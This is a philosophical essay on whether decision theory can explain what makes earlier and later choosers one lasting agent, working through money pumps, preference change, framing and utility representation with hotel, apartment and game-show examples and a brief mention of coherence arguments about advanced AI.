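# Whether decision theory can explain what makes one lasting agent

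## What does decision theory take for granted about the agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its central rule is to take the option with the best result on average, judged by those wants and beliefs. To apply the rule, one must first know which wants and beliefs belong to the same agent. The answer seems obvious when one person makes one choice, but the question becomes harder over months and years, as people change their minds about what matters to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of choice can explain what makes an earlier and a later chooser one agent, or has to assume it. They discuss the problem under several names, including the unity of agency, diachronic agency (agency over a stretch of time) and time-slice rationality.

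Suppose someone has booked a city room for a week in August. On Monday they pay $50 to exchange it for a seaside room, and on Tuesday they pay another $50 to change back, having learned nothing new about the weather, the rooms or the trip in between. They end up with the same booking they had on Sunday and $100 less.

This record fits one chooser with inconsistent preferences who paid twice to end up back at the starting point. It fits two consistent choosers, one on Monday and another on Tuesday, equally well. Monday's chooser would have paid up to $80 for the sea and Tuesday's up to $80 for the city, so each paid $50 for something they valued at $80. The hotel's ledger would contain the same entries under the same name in either case.

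### Preference, credence and utility

A preference is an agent's ranking, at some time, of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many economists equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, whereas most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On the philosophers' view, the ledger leaves out some facts about the hotel guest. But those facts are judgments made on Monday and judgments made on Tuesday, so we again have to ask whose judgments they are.

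A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. Say that Monday's guest has a credence of 0.7 in a sunny week, and puts the seaside room at 10 in sun and 2 in rain, and the city room at 6 in any weather. Leaving the fee aside:

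seaside room: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

city room: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.0

Expected utility theory tells this guest to take the sea.

Utilities come from preferences over gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If the person finds a lottery between those two exactly as good as Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The values for Amsterdam and Cardiff are arbitrary. Setting them at 1 and 5 would give Bangkok a utility of 4 without any change in the person's preferences.

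For the same reason, the method can't compare how much two people value an outcome. Both might rank the cities alike and accept the same lottery, even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option. So the measure works only within a single ranking. If one ranking covers Monday and Tuesday, we can ask whether the guest gained or lost overall, but two rankings give no common scale for adding Monday's gain to Tuesday's. We therefore have to know how many rankings there are before we can add the gains.

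### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem states which patterns of preference a utility function can describe. The best-known one comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book that sets out from "the endeavor of the individual to obtain a maximum of utility". It concerns preferences over lotteries and has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
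- Transitivity: if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two options, with the same probability, does not reverse their order.

A preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks options by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

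In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Savage (1972) treated an act as an assignment of a consequence to each possible state of the world, and laid down postulates for preferences among acts. He derived a utility function and a unique set of credences from preferences that obey these postulates, rather than assuming probabilities from the start. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, describe the system's ingredients as states, consequences, acts and a preference relation that represents the preferences of "an idealized rational agent".

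There is one relation, then, and it already has an owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces the symbol for it by saying how "the agent we are interested in" ranks two options. No axiom says which rankings to gather under the symbol, and the hotel case shows how much depends on that. Gather Monday's and Tuesday's rankings into one relation, add the assumption that the guest would rather have $100 than not, and any utility function u would have to satisfy three conditions:

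u(seaside room, $50 poorer) > u(city room)

u(city room, $100 poorer) > u(seaside room, $50 poorer)

u(city room) > u(city room, $100 poorer)

Together, the guest's rankings require the city room to have a higher utility than itself, so no utility function fits them and the guest has violated transitivity. If Monday's rankings go in one relation and Tuesday's in another, the contradiction disappears and each relation can have its own utility function. The theorem is true on both ways of sorting the rankings, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Decision theorists call a losing series of trades like this one a money pump and use it to argue for transitivity, but the argument works only if a single agent bears the loss.

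Savage's theory makes "no formal reference to time". It treats what people ordinarily think of as a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy. His example is a cook who must decide whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten egg into a bowl with five good ones. "Break it, and in case of disaster have toast" and "break it, and in case of disaster take the family to a restaurant" are two separate acts, and the cook picks one now. By the same method, Monday's guest would choose a policy for the whole week, such as taking the seaside room and keeping it, and would have no further decision to make on Tuesday.

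Savage thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life with this method, since no human being could do the work. He recommended it for small, self-contained problems. The hotel booking is small enough, but it goes wrong because Tuesday's ranking differs from the one that selected the policy, and a theory without time cannot represent that change. Savage says only that a person cannot "simultaneously" prefer each of two acts to the other. He comes closer to the problem when he describes how he would react to noticing that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f. He would feel uncomfortable, look again, and find that at least one of these was not a preference, "at any rate not any more". That preference has lapsed over time, and Savage assumes that the same person held it and gave it up.

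One could instead let the ranking determine the agent. Ross writes in *The Economic Agent* that in postwar economic theory an agent is "a reference point for ascription of a utility function". A standard condition on such agents is the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Ross states it, roughly, an agent who gives up y and a further cost c to get x will never give up x and c to get y. If x is the seaside room, y is the city room and c is $50, the condition forbids the pair of exchanges made at the hotel, so on this definition no single agent made both. Ross accepts this consequence. Writing about the theory of general equilibrium (the study of whole economies in which every market clears), he says that if a change of utility function is a change of agent, that is an excellent reason not to identify the theory's agents with people.

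The definition may work very well for modelling markets, which is Ross's interest, but it settles the hotel case only by stipulation, and the stipulation has a serious drawback. If every lapse in consistency marks the arrival of a new agent, no agent is ever inconsistent over time, so advice to be consistent over time can't correct anyone.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that taking the best means to one's ends requires obeying the core rules of decision theory only for agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. That seems a fair account of why many people would be annoyed with themselves at the hotel desk. It does not settle whether Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest are the same agent, because the wish for stability also belongs to someone at a particular time, and Monday's guest may have it while Tuesday's does not.

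### Agents, human beings and moments

The synchronic question is which attitudes belong to one agent at a single moment, and the diachronic question is which belong to one agent over time. Answering one question does not answer the other. Suppose the August booking belongs to a couple, one of whom loves the sea and the other museums. Both sets of preferences exist on Monday evening, and whatever happens on Tuesday, it is unclear whether the agent that evening is the couple or each partner.

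Decision theory allows many kinds of things to count as an agent. Savage allowed his "person" to be a family, a corporation or a nation, and Ross reports that economists treat as agents everything from groups of neurons to the population of a country. *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* argues that judging acts by their consequences does not require the individual as a fixed unit, and that units of agency can overlap. Hofmeyr and Ross, in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, likewise hold that people take part in several levels of economic agency, including that of groups they identify with temporarily.

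The convention is stricter for decisions made over time. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* that when a person makes a sequence of decisions, theorists usually analyse it as if a distinct "transient agent" made each one. Each transient agent asks what "I-now" should do, not what the person over time should do. The standard theory also leaves out planning and identity, which Gold takes to be part of agency. *Guard against temptation* treats the person at a moment and the person over time as different units of agency, each with its own judgments. The standard model therefore assumes two choosers in the hotel example, so it is not evidence that the guest really is two agents.

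The same human being went to the desk twice, which is enough for the hotel to know whom to bill but doesn't settle whether the same agent went both times. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, separates two things that "the same" can mean here. Identity as continuity links a human being to earlier stages of the same life, and it is compatible with massive changes in what that person cares about. Identity as integration requires a continuing commitment to hold the parts of one's life together by some standard of coherence. The guest has continuity but may or may not have integration. In *Agency and time*, his introduction to a group of handbook chapters, Ferrero (2022) describes a similar proposal in Marya Schechtman's discussion of personal identity, that a unified set of motives may be necessary for an action to count as a person's own, although the person's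 identity is much messier and survives conflict and change. An agent also need not be a single human being, since a corporation, if it is an agent, can outlast everyone who works for it.

Writers on these questions also divide a life into shorter units of different kinds. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment, considered apart from their past and future. In the metaphysics of identity, it has almost no duration and so is too short to do anything. Ferrero prefers "temporal selves". A temporal self is an agent during the short stretch in which it can directly think, decide and act. This stretch is about as long as what William James called the specious present, the brief interval that a person experiences as now. A temporal self moves forward with time, overlaps with the ones just before and after it, and can care about things that are decades away, but it cannot act at another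 time. Monday's guest can intend to go to the sea in August, and can make changing back harder, but cannot make Tuesday's decision.

Everyone who lasts longer than a few moments is a succession of temporal selves in this sense, however steady their values are. The existence of temporal selves therefore does not show that the hotel had two agents. It shows only why there could have been two, since on each occasion the present self decides whether to keep or drop the values it finds in place.

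An agent's evaluative standpoint is the set of preferences, values and priorities it uses to rank its options. If two choosers visited the hotel, the evaluative standpoint is what changed overnight. Some might call this a "frame", but that word has two other common meanings. One, used by psychologists and economists, is a way of describing options. The same room may attract a guest when described as "five minutes from the beach" and put the guest off when described as "an hour from the museums", even though the guest's values are the same.

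Redescribing the options can also remove an apparent inconsistency. If the rooms had been for Monday night and Tuesday night, one person could consistently have wanted a night in each, which is why both exchanges here concern the same week in August. But if we could redescribe options without limit, we could make anyone's choices consistent. For example, we could count a room "given up on Monday and missed on Tuesday" as a new option.

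In research on artificial agents, a frame can be an observer's way of dividing a system from its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a thermostat is an agent depends partly on where the observer draws its boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system.

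### What an explanation would have to supply

Explanations of an agent's unity can easily become circular. Ferrero imagines someone who is reluctant to go on acting from an earlier standpoint and who reasons: I will embrace it, because it is me. Suppose Tuesday's guest, who no longer cares for the sea, reasons this way. If "me" means the continuous human being, the statement is true but gives no reason to keep Monday's values, since human beings often outlive their values. If it means an integrated agent who shares Monday's standpoint, the statement assumes what is in doubt, that Tuesday's guest shares that standpoint. Ferrero concludes that the justification must go in the opposite direction, because the later self must take up the standpoint before there is an integrated agent to appeal to.

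To avoid circularity, an explanation would have to name a relation between Monday's choice and Tuesday's that can be established without already knowing whether one agent made both. The relation should hold if the guest is one agent who chose inconsistently, and fail if two agents, each consistent, made the choices. Consistency between the choices cannot be that relation, because then no agent could ever be inconsistent over time.

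Three kinds of account suggest what could make the guest one agent across both days. Utility accounts propose a single ranking, or a single utility function, that covers the choices on both days. Planning accounts, of which Michael Bratman's is the best known, propose intentions that settle later questions in advance and so tie Tuesday's conduct to Monday's. Control accounts start from the idea, which Abel and colleagues also use, that an agent steers outcomes toward a goal, and they propose one goal that governs all the behaviour, as a set temperature governs a thermostat. Each account could easily assume the single agent without explaining it. A utility account could do this in the choice of which rankings to combine, a planning account in the assumption that Monday's plan is still the guest's own on Tuesday, and a control account in whatever keeps the goal fixed. An account that does this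 leaves open the possibility that the guest was only a series of choosers, each rational for as long as it lasted.

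## Why do consistency arguments need preferences to stay the same?

If consistency were what made the hotel guest a single agent, no single agent could have made both exchanges. The same difficulty arises for every requirement of consistency in decision theory. As a general argument, which we can call the presupposition argument, it goes as follows:

1. A requirement of consistency rules out a combination of attitudes only when one agent holds all of them. If you prefer tea to coffee and your sister prefers coffee to tea, neither of you has made a mistake.
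2. To apply such a requirement, therefore, one must first settle which attitudes belong to the same agent.
3. The only conditions that decision theory places on an agent's attitudes are requirements of consistency.
4. Using those requirements to settle which attitudes belong to the same agent would mean applying them before settling where they apply, which is circular.
5. So decision theory cannot explain what makes a set of attitudes one agent's. It has to take this as given.

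A critic could challenge any of the first four steps. They might deny the first, that consistency binds attitudes only within an agent, by pointing to a committee that approves a bridge in March and rejects it in April, after half its members have been replaced. The committee seems inconsistent even though nobody on it has changed their mind. But we criticise the committee because we already treat it as an agent that should act consistently with its past decisions, so the example fits the first step.

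A better objection is that we don't have to settle who the agents are before we interpret their preferences. Someone reading a pile of unsigned letters to a newspaper might work out what the writers want and how many there are at the same time, revising both guesses until the letters make sense. Consistency would then be evidence that one person wrote several of the letters. This seems right, so the argument doesn't rule out using consistency to detect agents. But two people could agree about everything and still be two writers. The objection would defeat the argument only if being one agent were nothing more than being best interpreted as one.

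One could object to the third step by enlarging decision theory to cover more than consistency, for instance by adding the desires behind preferences. Whether this helps depends on whether the theory can use these additions without assuming a single agent. One could also accept the circularity in the fourth step and turn it into a definition, as Ross does for the agents of economic theory, but then no agent could ever be inconsistent over time.

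### One trader or three

The best-known argument for consistent preferences is the money pump, and it shows where such arguments assume a single agent. Suppose someone's preferences are cyclical, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They own A, prefer more money to less, and will pay $1 for any exchange that brings something they prefer. On Monday a dealer offers them C for A and $1, on Tuesday B for C and $1, and on Wednesday A for B and $1. They accept each offer, and end up with A again and $3 less.

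The argument works only if the person cannot use the goods until the trading is over. The forum post *consistencies as meta preferences* describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person repeatedly pays to travel the same loop and is not making a mistake, because they get something they want at each stop. So suppose the dealer keeps A, B and C in a warehouse until Thursday.

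Now give each day's choice to a different day's self, with these rankings:

| Day | Ranking, best first | Trade accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | C, A, B | A and $1 for C |
| Tuesday | B, C, A | C and $1 for B |
| Wednesday | A, B, C | B and $1 for A |

The trades and the loss are the same, but no self has cyclical preferences. Each self has a coherent ranking and paid for something it ranked higher. All three would also agree that A with $3 less is worse than A, so the trades left things worse by everyone's standards. Three housemates could lose money in the same way if they took turns paying to exchange the living-room sofa. We might advise them to coordinate, but we wouldn't say that any of them had cyclical preferences.

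If the housemates voted, two out of three would favour A over B, two would favour B over C, and two would favour C over A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. A household that followed the majority would have the same cyclical preferences as the first trader. So the three trades could come from one trader with cyclical preferences, from a household with a bad voting rule, or from three consistent selves who never consulted one another.

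The money pump argument therefore needs preferences to stay the same. If the trader held all three preferences from Monday to Wednesday, we can blame the loss on the combination. If the preferences changed along the way, the change may have caused the loss, and the requirement that preferences not be cyclical does not prohibit such changes. Monday's self might have avoided the loss by foreseeing the later trades and declining the first, but this foresight would not combine the three days' rankings into a single ranking.

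### Thoma on what a money pump can prove

Thoma argues that money pumps fail to establish a general requirement against cyclical preferences, even for people whose preferences never change. Her example is a search for an apartment. Three are available at the same rent:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| Medium | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
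| Large | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

The searcher prefers the medium apartment to the small one because it has more space and a better view. They prefer the large one to the medium one for its space and commute, and the small one to the large one for its view and commute. Two of the three considerations support each preference, as in the household vote. The searcher accepts a rental agency's offer of the small apartment, then its offers to switch to the medium one, to the large one, and finally back to the small one for $25.

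Paying $25 for an apartment one could have had for free looks foolish, but Thoma shows that it is hard to say why. Decision theorists usually judge a choice by the chooser's own preferences between complete outcomes. By that standard, "the small apartment and $25 less" is just another outcome in the loop. The searcher prefers it to the large apartment but prefers the other two outcomes to it. Similarly, the searcher prefers the large apartment to the medium one but prefers the other two outcomes to it. So the preferences alone give no basis for saying that the searcher may settle for the large apartment but may not end up $25 poorer in the small one.

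Some decision theorists argue instead that people with cyclical preferences can't choose rationally at all, because whatever they take, they prefer something else. Thoma considers this argument circular. It relies on a rule against taking an option when one prefers another, which makes obvious sense for people who have a most preferred option. But people with cyclical preferences can't follow that rule when choosing among all the options, and a different rule might suit them better. One such rule, which Schwartz proposed in 1972, would let the searcher take any of the three apartments but not a fourth that is tiny and windowless with a two-hour commute. Justifying the usual rule requires assuming that preferences are orderly, so one can't use it to show that they must be.

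Thoma's solution is to judge choices by more basic desires, such as the desire for a view, a short commute or money. By this standard, the searcher's choices can be criticised, because the searcher has lost $25 and gained nothing else that they desire. Thoma proposes that a series of choices is irrational if it leaves a person with less of something they desire and no compensation, when their desires would have supported every step of another series that avoided this loss.

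But giving up cyclical preferences is only one way to avoid the loss. The searcher could keep them and refuse just one of the trades, through resolute choice or some other policy. This is compatible with the searcher's desires, which don't determine how many square metres a view of a lake is worth. Several rankings of the apartments fit those desires, and at least one supports refusing.

One might reply that anyone who refuses a trade must have preferred to refuse it. Thoma considers this option too, and takes a preference to be a disposition to choose one thing over another when only those two are on offer. On this reading nobody can act against a preference between two options, but preferences can change from one offer to the next. The possibilities are then as follows:

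| Preferences | Stable during the trades | Changing during the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Not cyclical | The agent avoids the loss | The agent may suffer the loss |
| Cyclical | The agent suffers the loss | The agent avoids the loss if the change comes at the right trade |

Thoma gives an example of consistent preferences that change at the wrong time. For the first two offers, a person searching for an apartment ranks the large one first, the medium one second and the small one third. By the last offer, the person ranks the small apartment first, even at a cost of $25. Both rankings are consistent, and both fit the same desires about space, views and commuting. So successive selves can rank things differently, and lose money as a result, without any change in their basic desires.

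Thoma also uses the puzzle of the self-torturer, which comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Someone wears a device with 1,000 settings that run from no pain to agony, and earns $10,000 for each step up. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step seems worth taking. Suppose that at every moment this person has an orderly ranking of the settings, with a definite last one they would accept. They could still go all the way up if their ranking kept changing, so that the last acceptable setting was always beyond the one they were considering.

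Stable and orderly preferences would prevent this, but they seem needlessly strict. A self-torturer who has settled on stopping at 300 would also have to refuse, years later, a single step from 300 to 301 when no further steps were on offer. Still, people often forget which offers they have had and can't predict the next ones, so keeping preferences stable may be safer than relying on changing them at the right moment. Thoma points out that this advantage disappears if we assume, as the simple version of the theory does, that the agent knows all the offers in advance.

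For Thoma, the desire for stable dispositions to choose is decisive. If the searcher has this desire and has already settled on a ranking, switching to another frustrates it, even if the searcher's other desires would have allowed either. Thoma finds nothing strange in this desire. But taking the best means to one's ends can't require anyone to have a particular end, so the money pump gives a reason against cyclical preferences only to people who want stability. Thoma finds it ironic that many decision theorists distrust resolute choice, since their own requirements presuppose a more thorough stability than resolute choice does.

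### Whose desire for stability?

A desire for stability can keep a series of choices consistent, so it might explain what makes successive selves one agent. In the Monday-to-Wednesday example, the trader owns C on Tuesday, and the dealer offers B for $1. If Tuesday's self wants to go on choosing as Monday's did, and has no strong reason to favour B, it will keep C. The trading then stops after the trader has spent one dollar, with the outcome that Monday's self ranked first.

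As with the hotel guest, however, Monday's self may have the desire for stability and Tuesday's may not. Monday's self could also want that desire to last, but Tuesday's self may lack this second desire too, and any further desire of the same kind would have the same problem. In most people, the desire for stability may simply recur each morning, out of habit or upbringing. But then the person's choices are stable only because one particular desire is, and we have no explanation of why that desire lasts.

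Tuesday's self could satisfy its desire for stable dispositions by adopting a new ranking and keeping it from then on. It has a reason to keep Monday's ranking only if it counts Monday's dispositions among its own. If "its own" means "belonging to the same agent", the explanation assumes what it was meant to explain.

We could avoid the circularity by saying that Tuesday's self wants to choose as this human being chose yesterday, since everyone can agree about which human being that was. But the desire then looks rather odd, like wanting to order whatever the last person at the table ordered. A series of separate agents could also satisfy it if each copied the one before. Anyone who thinks one lasting agent requires more than such copying will need a different explanation.

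Thoma can take the agent for granted because she is not trying to explain its unity. The title of the forum post about the taxi loop suggests that consistency is a "meta preference", a preference about one's preferences. Thoma avoids that complication. If preferences are dispositions to choose, then wanting them to be stable is an ordinary desire about one's own behaviour, and other desires, such as for money or a view, can outweigh it. If the hotel guest woke up on Tuesday with no interest in the sea, the desire for stability might not be enough to make them keep the seaside room. That desire works best when the underlying desires have stayed the same and leave some room for choice.

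### Doody on why fickleness looks irrational

Most people would still say the hotel guest had been foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality…*, tries to explain this reaction without assuming any requirement that links one time to another. Time-slice rationality is the view that all basic requirements of rationality concern a single moment. Doody leaves open whether this view is true and asks why it would seem false even if it were.

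Doody's main example is a game show. Box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday, and the contestant knows this. In the first round the contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes, and in the second round takes one box home. The contestant slightly prefers the beach and puts the voucher in box B. Then they think about how much fun it would be to ski, change their mind and take box A, without the voucher. They would have been better off putting the voucher in box A. Doody calls this diachronic misfortune, meaning that a series of actions has led to a worse outcome, by the agent's own standards, than another available series would have.

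Was it a mistake to put the voucher in box B? Let p be the contestant's credence, in the first round, that they will have come to prefer skiing by the second, and suppose that they will take whichever holiday they then prefer. The expected utilities are:

voucher with the beach: p × u(skiing) + (1 − p) × u(beach and $50)

voucher with skiing: p × u(skiing and $50) + (1 − p) × u(beach)

Suppose that the voucher adds the same amount of utility, v, to either holiday. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − p)v − pv, or (1 − 2p)v, which is zero or more as long as p is at most one half. So betting on the beach is permissible unless the contestant thinks a change of mind is more likely than not. With a 30 per cent chance of a change, for example, the contestant has a 70 per cent chance of using a voucher in box B and a 30 per cent chance of using one in box A.

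The utilities of the two holidays cancel out, so the contestant doesn't have to compare how much they enjoy the beach now with how much they would enjoy skiing after a change of mind. That comparison would be impossible if the two rankings had no common scale. Only the value of the voucher has to stay the same. The contestant can treat their later preference as an uncertain event to predict and bet on.

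Both choices were therefore reasonable when the contestant made them, but the pair looks irrational. In a second show, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch. The host has rolled a die to place them, and everyone knows there is a five in six chance that the ranch is in box B. A contestant who prefers the ranch puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch is in box A after all, and takes box A without the voucher. This is also diachronic misfortune, but it looks like bad luck rather than irrationality.

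Doody's explanation is that only the first contestant could have hidden the misfortune. If they had taken the beach holiday and the voucher, they would have looked like someone who knew what they wanted all along. The second contestant can't do this, because the audience knows where the prizes are and can guess which one the contestant hoped for. Doody argues that people have a standing desire to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves. He suggests that this desire evolved because people who depend on cooperation want partners whose behaviour they can predict, and someone who can't predict even their own preferences is not a promising partner. He admits that this account is speculative, though he cites psychological research on how much people care about appearing consistent, even in private. If the first contestant has this desire and nothing outweighs it, taking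 the skiing holiday in the second round is a mistake judged by what they want in that round alone, without any requirement that covers both rounds together.

The desire to look steady does not always prevail. In an example from Sartre, a young man must choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. In Doody's version, he joins the army, completes his training, and then goes home to her. He too would have done better to stay with her from the start, but few people would call him irrational. Doody gives several reasons. Far more is at stake than a voucher, months have gone by, and the decision is partly about what kind of person to be. When someone's central values have changed, Doody writes, "the story of who you were has ended", and that person may want to impress a different audience and may even want to disown the earlier choice.

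A harder case for Doody is a solitary alien that doesn't care how anyone sees it. If the alien put the voucher in one box and took the other, it would still seem irrational to many of us, although on Doody's account it need not have made a mistake. He replies that we learned to judge rationality among people who have to cooperate, and that we use the word "irrational" partly to pressure them to be predictable. We may be unable to stop applying the same standard to the alien. That is a reason to distrust our reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong.

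Doody explains better than Thoma why the desire should still be there on Tuesday, which is that other people keep it alive. The hotel clerk remembers the guest's face and will form an opinion of anyone who comes back to reverse yesterday's exchange. But the clerk is tracking a human being, and a new self can have practical reasons to care about an old reputation. The new owner of a restaurant may honour vouchers that the previous owner sold, to protect the restaurant's good name, and this doesn't make the two owners one person. In the same way, each new self could try to fit in with what the one before had done. Doody explains very well why these selves would look like one agent, and why we would scold them when they didn't, but this doesn't show that they are one agent.

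### One outcome under two descriptions

The rankings in these examples change over time. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, argues that one person can rationally rank the same outcome in two ways at once, depending on how they describe it. This contradicts a principle that almost all decision theorists accept, that how an outcome is described should not affect how much one values it.

Bermúdez is interested in people whose preferences depend on how something is described, even though they know the descriptions fit the same thing. In the usual experiments on framing, people do not notice this, and often correct themselves when someone points it out. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his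 daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter would be the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He accepts that truly cyclical preferences are irrational, but claims that these are different, because people always prefer an outcome under some description.

He thinks such preferences can be rational because some reasons have force only under a particular description. Someone who thinks of the sacrifice only as a religious duty will hardly feel a father's reasons against it. A person facing a complicated decision ought to consider all the reasons, and so may have to look at the decision under several descriptions and respond differently to each.

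Bermúdez also applies the idea to self-control. In one experiment he cites, children could have a treat at once or wait for a bigger one. The experimenters told some of them to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, and these children waited 13 minutes on average. Those who thought of them as yummy and chewy waited 5. Similarly, an adult might plan to stop after one glass of wine. Later in the evening they prefer a second glass to a clear head in the morning, but they prefer having resisted temptation to a second glass. A clear head and having resisted temptation are the same outcome, and under the second description the person can keep to the plan and still do what they most prefer. This seems a realistic account of how people talk themselves out of a second glass. But "having resisted temptation" will appeal much more to someone who still regards the plan as their own. A self with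 no attachment to the earlier plan might see only a choice between wine and no wine.

Critics reply that a rational chooser has to compare across descriptions. Guala (2022), in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations*, objects that Bermúdez confuses preferences with the reasons, desires and emotions that go into them. Agamemnon has strong reasons on both sides, but to form a rational preference he must weigh them coherently against one another. Bermúdez answers that this is not always possible, because reasons can stop influencing a person who sets aside the description that goes with them. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, finds this answer insufficient. Even if some reasons do stop influencing the person, it follows only that they play no part in a preference formed without the description, not that preferences themselves depend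 on descriptions.

Dohrn also asks what would show that a person has both preferences. Bermúdez's other main example is Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, and bravely taking the throne to backing out. Killing the king is evidence that Macbeth preferred to take the throne, but we could say that he only wished he could do his duty, not that he also preferred to. Bermúdez points to Macbeth's regret as evidence of the second preference. As Dohrn says, the regret could equally come from a change of preference after the murder, or from a wish that Macbeth had all along but didn't act on. It is difficult to see what observation would decide between these explanations.

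Richard Pettigrew, in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022), offers two other ways to describe such people. On Dohrn's reading, if a ranking records what a person judges to be better, then Agamemnon judges neither option better, and if it summarizes how a person is disposed to act, then he moves from one consistent ranking to another as he thinks about the problem. On the second description, Agamemnon's conflict is very like the three days of trading, except that the changes take minutes.

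The critics seem right about action. Agamemnon can't both sacrifice his daughter and spare her, and if he chooses deliberately, he must weigh the reasons on each side against each other. But this requirement also applies only within one agent. If two generals commanded the fleet, one caring only about the will of Artemis and the other only about the girl, they would have to argue, bargain or fight, but neither would be irrational for failing to combine the other's reasons with his own. Guala's requirement applies to Agamemnon because both sets of reasons are already his.

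## Can a utility function describe an agent whose values change?

No utility function fits the hotel guest's two exchanges if the outcomes are described only as rooms and sums of money. A fuller description of the outcomes might allow one to fit. Someone who carries an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones hasn't changed their mind about umbrellas, because they have wanted to stay dry and travel light all along. If every apparent change of values could be explained by a steadier want like this, one broad utility function could describe a person's values over a whole life, and perhaps the agent would be whatever that function described.

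The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes never change and are the same for everyone. On their account, heroin users want euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so they take more heroin without any change in what they want. Similarly, people stopped wearing shoulder pads because the pads no longer gave them the social distinction they had always wanted.

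In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) accept that some changes work this way. If you learn that the lottery ticket in my left hand is the winner, you will prefer it to the one in my right, but only because you already wanted to win. They call the preference for that ticket derived, and call a preference fundamental if no other preference justifies or underlies it. Fundamental preferences seem to change too. An outgoing person might get a letter about a death in the family and lose all interest in company. The letter contains information, but it doesn't show that parties were a poor means to something else the person wanted. Heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences presumably have their physical basis, so we should expect it to alter them. Stigler and Becker show that one can describe such cases with fixed tastes, but they don't show that the tastes stayed fixed.

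### A function that fits every history

Stigler and Becker at least had to find a believable want behind each change. There is a much cheaper method. Treat whole histories as the outcomes, then give a utility of 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other:

u(city on Sunday, sea on Monday, city on Tuesday, $100 poorer) = 1

u(any other history) = 0

The hotel guest did as well as anyone could by this function. But the forum post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any observed behaviour is compatible with having coherent preferences. Both draw on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who used the point to argue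 that a system can maximise a utility function without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

A function of this kind can describe any change of values, but only because one can be written to fit any behavior. If the guest had thrown the $100 into the sea, a different one would have fitted that. The guest also can't use such a function to make decisions, such as whether to change rooms on Tuesday morning, because which history gets the 1 depends on what the guest is about to do.

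A utility function also can't show how many agents there are. Suppose a bus driver in Lima and a dentist in Oslo have never met, and a function assigns 1 to the combined history of everything they both did last year and 0 to every other history. That function covers them both, but nobody would conclude that they are one agent. So the fact that one function covers Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest can't show that they are one agent either.

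Some people do care about histories. The traveller who kept paying to go round the loop from Berkeley did, and someone else may want both to have kept a promise and to get what keeping it brings about. We can't simply ban such preferences, so we need a way to tell a real preference for a history from one invented to fit the record.

### Broome on telling outcomes apart

The philosopher John Broome looked for a rule of this kind. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences go round in a circle, yet they make sense. We can remove the circle by splitting "home"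 in two:

home, with no mountain refused > Rome > mountaineering > home, having refused the mountain

The problem is that this device, like redescribing the hotel rooms, can make any agent's preferences orderly. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences also form an orderly ranking.

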